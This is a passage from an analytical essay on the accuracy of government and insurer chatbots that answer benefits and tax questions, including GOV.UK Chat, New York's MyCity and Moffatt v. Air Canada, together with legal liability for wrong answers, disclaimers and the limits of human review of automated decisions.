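The formula also counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. If a reference has ten facts, ten claims that restate only five of them get full recall, so an answer can leave out the exception that decides someone's case and still score perfectly. The checker may also have been too lenient. It was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 11 under test. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. Against a 10-fact reference, the checker would have to accept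 about 21 of its 27 claims for it to score 0.87, though repetition may account for some of them.

The models answered from memory, without searching GOV.UK. A government chatbot normally retrieves the official page first, which should help most with rules that have changed recently. Majithia and colleagues leave tests with search to future work.

### The GOV.UK Chat pilots

GOV.UK Chat searches the guidance published on GOV.UK and answers only from that guidance. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the site, built it on Anthropic's Claude models. In two public pilots, one on the web and one in the government's phone app, more than 10,000 people asked it a total of about 26,000 questions. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%. Experts and automated tools marked an answer accurate only if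 it met every standard for published content. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question.

The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy applies to those answers, then of 1,000 such questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none. The chatbot therefore answers a much smaller share than the CitizenQuery models, which answered nearly everything. Answering fewer questions could be sensible if it avoids errors, but GDS has not published how many of the 120 the chatbot would have got wrong, so nobody outside GDS can tell whether it declines the right questions.

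During the web pilot, some people received no answer because the chatbot could not confidently interpret how they had phrased their question. GDS responded by letting it ask a clarifying question. This defers the answer, but usually only by seconds, since the user is still there to reply. It also deals with uncertainty that a better model cannot remove. If Joan asks whether she qualifies for home care without mentioning her savings, even a model that applies every rule correctly has to guess the amount or ask her for it.

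GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but gives no figures for this comparison. Its 90% figure is a share of answers, while the CitizenQuery scores measure overlap between facts, so the two are not comparable.

### After the public release

GDS put the chatbot in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could choose whether to turn the chatbot on. In its first weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says the chatbot performed the same as in the recent pilot, again without giving figures.

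The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British tax charity initiative, ran its own test of the GOV.UK chatbot in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot correctly said £5,000 of bank interest was below the £10,000 of savings income that requires a tax return, and added that other factors might require one. But when the testers asked about giving a house to a sister, it replied that no capital gains tax would arise. UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax on the gain despite receiving no money.

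The testers also asked whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to repay the government's winter heating payment. The chatbot's reply began with "No", which is right only if the person's total taxable income stays under £35,000. Someone who also received £3,000 in taxable rent would have an income of £36,000 and might have to repay the money. Later in its reply, the chatbot suggested checking the threshold, but someone who read only the first line would miss this. Asking about other income would have shown whether the person had to repay.

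LITRG thought the chatbot was less accurate on tax than GDS's 90% figure suggested, but noted that its own sample was much smaller. Tax may be harder than the average subject. The chatbot draws on the tax authority's public guidance but not its detailed manuals, according to *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

Consumer chatbots have similar trouble with conditions and exceptions. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the answers to many of the questions were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented outdated rules as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, which is a serious flaw in benefits guidance because Scotland runs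 some of its own benefits.

### Answers that change with the conversation

Two people can ask a chatbot the same question and get different answers. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal tested this with 8,011 real conversations between language models and people who had given their gender, age and ethnicity. The researchers placed each conversation before a new question and measured the probability that the model would answer "Yes". The questions on US government benefits contained all the facts needed to determine eligibility, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference.

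Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to say that a person was eligible after conversations with women or non-binary people than after conversations with men, although the eligibility rules did not depend on gender. The average effect on benefits questions was small, roughly 0.05 in log-odds, which would lower a 50% chance of "Yes" to about 49%. The effect on a particular question can be larger, and a small shift still affects many people if millions use the same chatbot.

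The question was worded the same way every time, so the experiment does not show that clumsy wording leads to worse answers. Some people may have stated their gender in the earlier conversation, and men and women may have discussed different subjects. An agency could reduce the problem by starting a fresh conversation for each eligibility question, but would lose facts the person had already supplied. Kearney and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy. Because their method does not require knowing the right answers, an agency can copy it cheaply.

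### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal in the city. The site carried a warning that answers might be wrong, and Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in early 2026 that he would shut it down.

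An employer who followed the chatbot's answer on tips could have faced a claim from his staff, and the chatbot's mistake would not have made his conduct lawful. His workers would have lost money without ever having used the chatbot. Whether someone who relies on a wrong answer can recover the loss from the organisation that provided the chatbot depends largely on whether that organisation is a business or a government.

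### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days, and the airline refused. He took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which ruled in his favour in February 2024.

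His claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's reply.

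Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which contradicted the airline's policy. Someone who kept no record will find such a misstatement harder to prove. LITRG advises GOV.UK Chat users to take screenshots.

**Negligence.** A chatbot can give a false answer even when the company has taken reasonable care. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the airline had offered little evidence that it had, so the ruling does not settle how much care is enough. A company that could show regular testing, quick corrections and 90% accuracy might defeat a similar claim, and a customer who got a wrong answer would then bear the loss.

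**Reasonable reliance.** The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read it. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. GOV.UK Chat also links to its sources but tells people in advance to check them, which would make reasonable reliance harder to prove.

**Loss.** Moffatt persuaded the tribunal that he would not have flown at the last minute if he had known he would have to pay the full fare. It awarded him C$650.88, the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. Damages for a misstatement are normally meant to put people in the position they would have been in without it. On this basis, Joan could claim the $2,400 she spent on an aide, but not the home care itself, which she was never entitled to.

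The ruling has attracted wide attention but has little legal authority. The tribunal handles small claims of up to C$5,000, a single member decided this case on written submissions, and its decisions do not bind any court. The reasoning is persuasive mainly because it applies old rules to a new kind of webpage. It also would not transfer easily to every private company. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the federal Medicare Act barred most of the state-law claims, and it might also bar a state-law claim by Joan over her insurer's chatbot.

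### Wrong advice from a US agency

Estoppel is a rule that stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably acted on it. A person misled by a business can sometimes rely on this rule, but the US Supreme Court has almost always refused to apply it to the federal government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the government's local agents told Idaho farmers that the government would insure their reseeded wheat. A published regulation excluded reseeded wheat, so the farmers could not collect when drought destroyed the crop.

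*Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981) concerned an answer much like the ones chatbots now give. Ann Hansen asked a Social Security employee whether she qualified for a benefit for widowed mothers. After about 15 minutes, he wrongly told her that she did not, and she left without filing an application. Under the agency's internal manual, staff were supposed to encourage people in doubt to apply. When Hansen learned of the mistake about a year later, she applied and received the 12 months of back payments the law allowed, but not the earlier payments she would have received if she had applied on the day of the interview. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the statute required a written application and the manual had no legal force.

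Charles Richmond, the claimant in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), was a retired Navy welder with a disability pension. He asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They described a rule that Congress had since changed and gave him an outdated leaflet. He took on extra work as a bus driver, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when a law authorises them, even if a government employee gave the claimant wrong advice.

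In *Richmond*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether estoppel could work against the federal government when the person is not asking for money from the Treasury, such as when she wants to avoid a penalty. The decision also does not bind states, which have their own estoppel doctrines. Some state courts allow estoppel to prevent serious injustice, so Joan might have a slim chance against a state Medicaid agency.

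A negligence claim like Moffatt's also fails against the federal government. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over federal employees' negligence, excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

Congress has made an exception for mistakes like the one in Hansen's case. Under a 1989 law, if someone fails to apply for Social Security because an officer or employee of the agency misinformed her about eligibility, the agency treats her as having applied on the day of the mistake, as long as she was eligible then. A chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee, so read literally, the law would now give Hansen a remedy if a clerk misled her but not if the agency's chatbot did.

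### A letter that was not a decision

Even an agency's own letter may not bind it. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer owed tax and a large interest charge. A tax officer entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter offering to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest, by a certain date. The taxpayer borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office later told him he still owed the interest.

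Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward sign of that conclusion. The officer had not decided to cancel the interest, so the letter did not amount to a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal definition of a decision had to adapt to agencies' growing use of automation.

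The majority's test is hard to apply to an automated system, since no official forms a conclusion about any individual case. It could also hurt people who want to challenge an automated refusal, because a court that reviews only decisions might find nothing to review. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem; social security law, for example, treats a decision by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head. But this rule covers only determinations, so a chatbot's answer about eligibility would still be guidance.

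### Blank and Osofsky on automated guidance

In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky examined the Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool from the US tax authority, the IRS. The tool asks people a series of questions and then tells them whether, for example, they can deduct an expense. Blank and Osofsky found that its answers sometimes departed from the law, both in the taxpayer's favour and against it. They attribute this to "simplexity", which means presenting complex law as simple without changing the law or pointing out the complications.

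If the tool wrongly allows a deduction, the taxpayer may later owe the tax, interest and a penalty. If it wrongly rules one out, she pays too much and will probably never find out, because the IRS has no reason to audit a return that claims too little.

Blank and Osofsky also argue that the burden falls unequally. Wealthier taxpayers can pay for professional advice, which may protect them from penalties if it proves wrong. People who rely on a free tool get a simplified version of the law and less protection. But for many of them the alternative is no help at all, and Blank and Osofsky accept that automated tools answer large numbers of questions quickly and cheaply.

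Their later study for ACUS reviewed automated guidance across the government and included interviews with officials. It led to the 2022 recommendations, in which ACUS advised agencies to keep their tools up to date, make clear which facts an answer depends on, explain its limits and offer a way to reach a person. ACUS also said users should be able to get a dated record of the exchange. It asked agencies to consider whether relying on an automated answer in good faith should be a defence against a penalty, and to announce what they decide.

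These recommendations do not bind agencies, and the one on penalties does not commit them to any particular answer. But penalties are the easiest case, because cancelling one leaves the tax in place and does not pay anyone a benefit that Congress has not authorised. It therefore avoids the main objection in *Richmond*.

### Should the public pay for wrong answers?

Defenders of the American rule argue first that it protects democratic control of public money. If a clerk's mistake could create a right to a benefit, staff could in effect change a statute by misdescribing it. Defenders also argue that the rule protects equal treatment, since without it two people with the same income and savings would get different benefits because one of them had spoken to a badly informed clerk. The Court in *Richmond* also feared a flood of claims, some of them fraudulent, and expected agencies that had to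 pay for their mistakes to give less advice. That would most hurt people who cannot afford private advice.

Chatbots strengthen one of these arguments because they can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, while a clerk's mistake affects only the people who see that clerk. If 10,000 people each lost $2,400, as Joan did, compensating them would cost $24 million.

Chatbots weaken some arguments for the rule that claimants bear the loss when an agency's guidance is wrong. An invented conversation with a clerk is hard to disprove, but an agency can log every chatbot answer, which makes fraud easier to detect. The agency can also find a repeated mistake, correct it and write to the people who received it. Claimants can do none of this, so the rule leaves the loss with the party least able to prevent it.

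The equality argument is strongest when someone asks for the benefit itself. It is weaker when someone asks to be repaid money they spent relying on an answer. Joan spent $2,400 that a neighbour who never asked did not, so repaying her gives her no advantage over the neighbour. The constitutional objection would still stop a US court from ordering such a payment without a statute, but Congress can pass one, as it did for Social Security applications.

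A harder objection to answer is that an agency facing liability might give less advice, either by closing its chatbot or by hedging every reply. But an agency that pays nothing for mistakes has little financial reason to stop its chatbot from guessing. Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, 10% of them wrongly, and one wrong answer in 20 causes a loss of $500. The losses total $250,000 a year. If telephone staff would have cost $8 per question, the chatbot saves up to $800,000 a year. With these figures, the agency could compensate everyone and still save money, but a few large losses or one widely repeated mistake could reverse the result. The argument for paying compensation is therefore stronger for small, typical losses than for unlimited ones.

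### What a disclaimer does

The British government advertised GOV.UK Chat as giving "instant, clear and reliable answers", but its terms make users responsible for checking the accuracy of those answers (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). The app's terms, which also apply to the chatbot, exclude liability for negligence and for the loss of "salary, benefits or other payments" (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK app*, March 2025). They also tell people to get professional or specialist advice before acting on the content. An official transparency record, also titled *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service), names a senior official responsible for the tool, though the terms leave users responsible for what they do with its answers.

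In the private sector, a disclaimer can prevent a duty of care from arising. In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a favourable credit reference for a company but added that it did so "without responsibility". An advertising agency relied on the reference and lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that an adviser can owe a duty of care to someone who relies on the advice, but that the bank's disclaimer had prevented one from arising.

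Consumers now have more protection. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor had disclaimed responsibility for a report on a modest house. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because the surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on the report and could insure against mistakes more easily than she could bear the loss. An insurer whose chatbot tells customers what their policies cover is in much the same position. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term or notice does not bind a consumer. The Act counts the activities of government departments as business, so the same test may apply to GDS's terms, although a user would first have to show that GDS owed her a duty of care.

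The UK chatbot terms of Equifax, a credit reference agency, and those of GDS do not exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. This exception rarely helps people who get a wrong answer about credit or benefits, because the harm they suffer is almost always financial. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, also don't compensate for purely financial loss. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data.

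In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A judge in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader who had seen ChatGPT's warnings would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not believed it, and Walters had not proven any loss. Someone who acts on an answer from her own insurer's chatbot has a stronger case, because the insurer offers the chatbot as a source of information about its own policies.

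US agencies need disclaimers less because the law already protects them, but a disclaimer can rule out a remaining exception. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its own mistaken written advice if the taxpayer asked for the advice in writing and gave accurate information. The IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant carries a notice that its answers are not this kind of advice.

In England, a hedge can have a similar effect. Courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has said under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), a tax case, the court required the statement to be "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification" and the taxpayer to have disclosed all the relevant facts. GOV.UK Chat's answer on the heating payment would probably fail the first requirement because it followed its "No" with advice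 to check the threshold. The pensioner also hadn't disclosed her full income, and full disclosure is harder when a chatbot tells people not to enter personal information.

A disclaimer has much less effect on a determination than on guidance. An insurer cannot avoid an appeal by saying that its denial may be inaccurate. If a lender's chatbot tells Joan that the lender would refuse her a loan, the lender may owe her the notice that credit law requires, whatever warnings the chatbot adds.

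A general disclaimer gives people little practical help. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes work to make sure that people see and understand the chatbot's warnings. In the app, one of three introductory screens reminds people that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources. GDS found that users expect such warnings and value the links, but that the chatbot felt more capable than they had expected (Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026)). The warning is the same for the 90% of answers that are accurate and the 10% that are not, so a pensioner cannot use it to work out which kind she has. If the answer instead said "This is right only if your total taxable income is under £35,000", she would know exactly what to check.

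## What human review adds

Deferring a case helps only if the reviewer decides it better than the machine would have. The rule for answering or deferring used one figure, h, for the chance that the reviewer is right. In practice, h depends on the reviewer's working conditions and on what she has already been shown of the machine's output.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the insurer's software recommends refusing Joan's rehabilitation, and a doctor reviews the case. The doctor needs time to read the notes and information that the software lacked or misread, such as a therapist's account of how Joan walked that morning. Without that information, she can only repeat the software's reasoning. She must also have the authority to approve the request, and disagreeing with the software must not count against her.

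*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats human oversight as more a problem of organisation than of screen design. It recommends training reviewers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and showing them the machine's confidence and limits when they decide. It also warns against letting overrides harm a reviewer's career, which is hard to avoid where managers count how many cases each person closes.

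Reviewers can find it hard to disagree with an AI recommendation even when nobody forbids it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends benefit decisions to caseworkers. According to a public register, the caseworker has the final say. In a workshop, a staff member from a civil society organisation pointed out that readers can't tell from the register what conditions a caseworker works under. The caseworker may be short of time, and she may have to justify herself in writing to quality-assurance staff each time she departs from the recommendation.

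Requiring caseworkers to justify only their disagreements with an AI's recommendations gives them an incentive to agree. Suppose a caseworker has 40 cases in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each. If she disagrees with ten recommendations and each justification takes 20 minutes, she has only seven minutes left to review each case. Agencies have good reasons to want overrides explained, but they could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where she agreed.

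### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on benefits. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

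Caseworkers were right 49% of the time on their own, 57% with the least accurate chatbots and 76% with the most accurate. They still got questions wrong with the best chatbots because they rejected many correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, although copying every suggestion would have given them 100%.

On 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers were right 38% of the time with no suggestion, 73% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The reviewer's h is therefore lower in the cases where the machine needs correcting.

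These figures give a rough test of when a reviewer improves on the machine. If the chatbot is right with probability a, a caseworker who sees its suggestions is right with probability

0.729 × a + 0.185 × (1 − a)

The caseworkers would be right more often than the chatbot only if the chatbot's accuracy were below 41%. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly. With a chatbot that accurate, the caseworkers would be right about 65% of the time. The real chatbot would probably do worse on these 35 questions, which were harder than average.

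The result doesn't mean that chatbots should answer alone, because the researchers asked the caseworkers, who cover a dozen programmes and do not decide SNAP applications, not to look anything up. In ordinary work they could open the manual, though it is less certain that they would. Caseworkers spent a median of about 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 without, so the suggestions neither saved time nor prompted much extra checking.

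Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions regardless of its quality, and their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy. Telling them to trust it more or less would not solve this, because they needed a way to identify which suggestions were wrong. Gosciak and colleagues propose quoting the policy word for word beside each answer, and are now testing whether that helps.

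Wrong AI answers can mislead experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. There is much less evidence on the doctors who review claims for insurers. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that an AI summary of the file may give these doctors a preconceived answer.

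### Overriding selectively

Reviewers can also override a machine in the wrong cases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how European Commission researchers tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each banker chose one loan applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how much a chosen applicant repaid. The applicants were real people who had earlier decided how much of a small loan to return.

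One group of participants worked alone, another got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third got them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they showed no gender preference, and with the generic AI they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. Human review therefore did not stop the discriminatory recommendations from affecting the outcome, even though the professionals followed neither AI closely. When an AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI.

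Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data support a weaker claim, that giving people the final say let existing biases towards their favourites back into the decisions, because personal preferences influenced choices just as much when there was no AI.

Human review can hurt a loan applicant whom the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues consider a loan officer who sees an uncertain prediction that an applicant is low risk and refuses her anyway. If officers do this more often to some groups, human review produces more discrimination than the model alone. Sargeant and colleagues find this more troubling than an officer agreeing with the model's uncertain refusal.

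### Where people improved the result

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave social workers an algorithm's support as they decided which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. The workers shifted investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm, and the researchers estimate that people and algorithm together would be more efficient and fairer than automation alone.

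This trial measured harm to children, whereas most experiments measure agreement with an answer key. The social workers also had a real decision to make and knew things about a family that a risk score may have left out. A doctor who reads only an AI's summary of Joan's file has no such advantage. However, because the trial compared them with workers who had no algorithm, the 21% measures the effect of giving workers the algorithm. The claim that workers improve on the algorithm alone rests on the researchers' estimates.

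A trial with Colorado's unemployment agency was less encouraging. Its adjudicators often have to question a worker and an employer who disagree about why a job ended. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggested topics and drafted questions, then tested it on real past cases. Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and its questions were much better than those in the agency's old files. But adjudicators who worked without it in the same trial did equally well and just as quickly.

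If the agency had compared the tool only with its old files, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that probably came from something else, such as the extra attention people give to work in a trial. The tool may still have made adjudicators' work more consistent, which would matter to claimants because their result can depend on who gets the file.

### Can oversight rules protect bad tools?

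Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argues that they fail because people can't reliably do the checking assigned to them. He adds that the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who signed. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that US policymakers are now making human review their default safeguard.

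Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review that justification. Avola's register entry would not be enough under this test, because it shows who has the final say but not how often caseworkers use that authority.

One reply is that people sometimes improve decisions, as the child protection trial suggests, so the evidence supports better conditions for review as much as distrust of it. HIIG, a German research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The bankers' decisions in the Commission's experiment did not support this claim about what people can contribute.

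A stronger reply is that agencies also adopt bad tools without promising human oversight. Robodebt removed the officers who used to check each file, and Michigan's fraud findings were less likely to hold up when no investigator had handled them. The Michigan comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to think removing human reviewers would have helped.

Institutional approval also cannot replace someone who can correct an individual case. A public review of the Medicaid software might find that it handles jointly owned property badly, but it would not find Joan's plot of land. Green's argument is most convincing against treating a reviewer as proof of safety, and much less convincing against having a reviewer at all.

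### How people respond to hedges

When a chatbot hedges, the person who asked has to act as the reviewer and decide whether to believe the answer, usually with less knowledge than a caseworker has.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge whether a language model's answer is right. They showed 301 people questions with models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants could not see the models' internal confidence, and most lacked the knowledge to judge the answers themselves.

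People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. An agency that adds three paragraphs of background to a doubtful answer may therefore make people more likely to act on that answer.

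In a second experiment, the explanations opened by expressing low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding is as much about people's reactions as about the models. Hedges will still mislead people if the internal confidence they match is badly calibrated.

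An answer's phrasing has a large effect on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements for each phrase, so small differences mean little. The large differences show why hedging every answer is a poor safeguard. If a chatbot that is right 90% of the time began every answer with "I'm not sure", most people might ignore its answers, and 90% of the ignored answers would have been right.

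First-person doubt seems to protect people from a model's mistakes better than impersonal doubt does. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who read "I'm not sure, but..." relied less on a model's wrong answers and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. Official guidance tends to use impersonal wording, such as "eligibility may depend on your circumstances".

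More detailed displays of uncertainty have not reliably improved decisions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

Shading the words made people agree with the model more. The other two displays lowered people's confidence in their own answers without changing how often they agreed with the model. People who saw a score for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links, apparently because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate, possibly because the questions were too hard. Each display also used a different method of estimating uncertainty,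 so the experiment can't separate the effect of the level of detail from the effect of the estimates.

### Clinician sign-off in the United States

Some US states forbid insurers to let AI make a medical denial alone. As of April 2026, nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Illinois allows only a "clinical peer" to deny care as medically unnecessary, KFF reports. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's own clinical history. California requires insurers to reassess their AI tools periodically, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect insurers' AI tools at any time.

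The sign-off rules have two large gaps. They mostly cover judgements of medical necessity, so an insurer may be able to refuse a service the plan excludes without a clinician's sign-off. They also don't cover most workers with employer insurance. Those workers are generally in plans that the employer funds itself, which the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act exempts from most state insurance rules. The Act requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but no federal guidance explains what that means when the insurer uses AI.

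Federal requirements for human review vary by programme. Medicare Advantage insurers must have a professional review medical-necessity denials, and they must not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's circumstances. In Medicaid plans run by private insurers, "an individual" with suitable expertise must make the decision to deny, though the rules do not mention AI. WISeR also requires a clinician's review.

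The state laws may not last. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and the administration has since asked Congress to override those it considers "cumbersome". The National Health Law Program argues in *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* that an executive order cannot override state law in this way. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare as of May, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and it had still not overridden the state laws by early December.

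### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, systems that assess creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The insurance category does not mention claims, so it may not cover software that a private insurer uses to refuse claims for treatment, even though it covers the software that set the patient's premium.

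Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These articles cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they do not set a minimum time for each case.

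These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for all three uses. Until then, applicants depend mainly on data protection law, including the right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

Compliance will be hard to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving automation bias requires knowing what the reviewer would have decided without it. The correct answer is also often disputed, since a reviewer who must protect fundamental rights may have to apply discrimination law where the supplier's statistical fairness measure gives a different result. When a loan officer agrees with a refusal, the file doesn't show whether she judged the case herself or deferred to the score. A lender could find out by hiding the score from officers in a random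 sample of cases and comparing their decisions with those made when the score is visible.

Awareness of bias may not be enough to prevent it. The bankers in the Commission's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but it still influenced them.

### Why check denials but not approvals?

Two reasons can justify letting software approve claims but requiring a person to deny them. A wrongful denial does more harm than a wrongful approval, and reviewers make mistakes of their own, so having them check approvals too could add errors.

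Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the software's mistakes and wrongly reverses 5% of its correct recommendations. As before, a wrongful denial costs $2,000 and a wrongful approval $400. Each review costs $50.

| | 100 recommended denials, 20 of them wrong | 100 recommended approvals, 10 of them wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes corrected | 10, saving $20,000 | 5, saving $2,000 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 4, costing $1,600 | 4.5 on average, costing $9,000 |
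| Cost of reviews | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Net result | $13,400 gain | $12,000 loss |

Reviewing the approvals does harm here even if the review is free, because each correct approval the reviewer reverses becomes a wrongful denial. Mello and colleagues likewise favour automating approval of requests that clearly qualify, since insurers approve most requests and automation frees reviewers for harder ones.

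With these figures, a reviewer must catch about 17% of the wrongful denials to justify the cost of review. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each rejection, the average reported for Cigna's PxDx, can hardly catch any mistake that requires reading the file. Even though professional review was required, Medicare Advantage insurers later reversed about 17% of their skilled nursing denials from June 2024, though new documents may explain some of those reversals.

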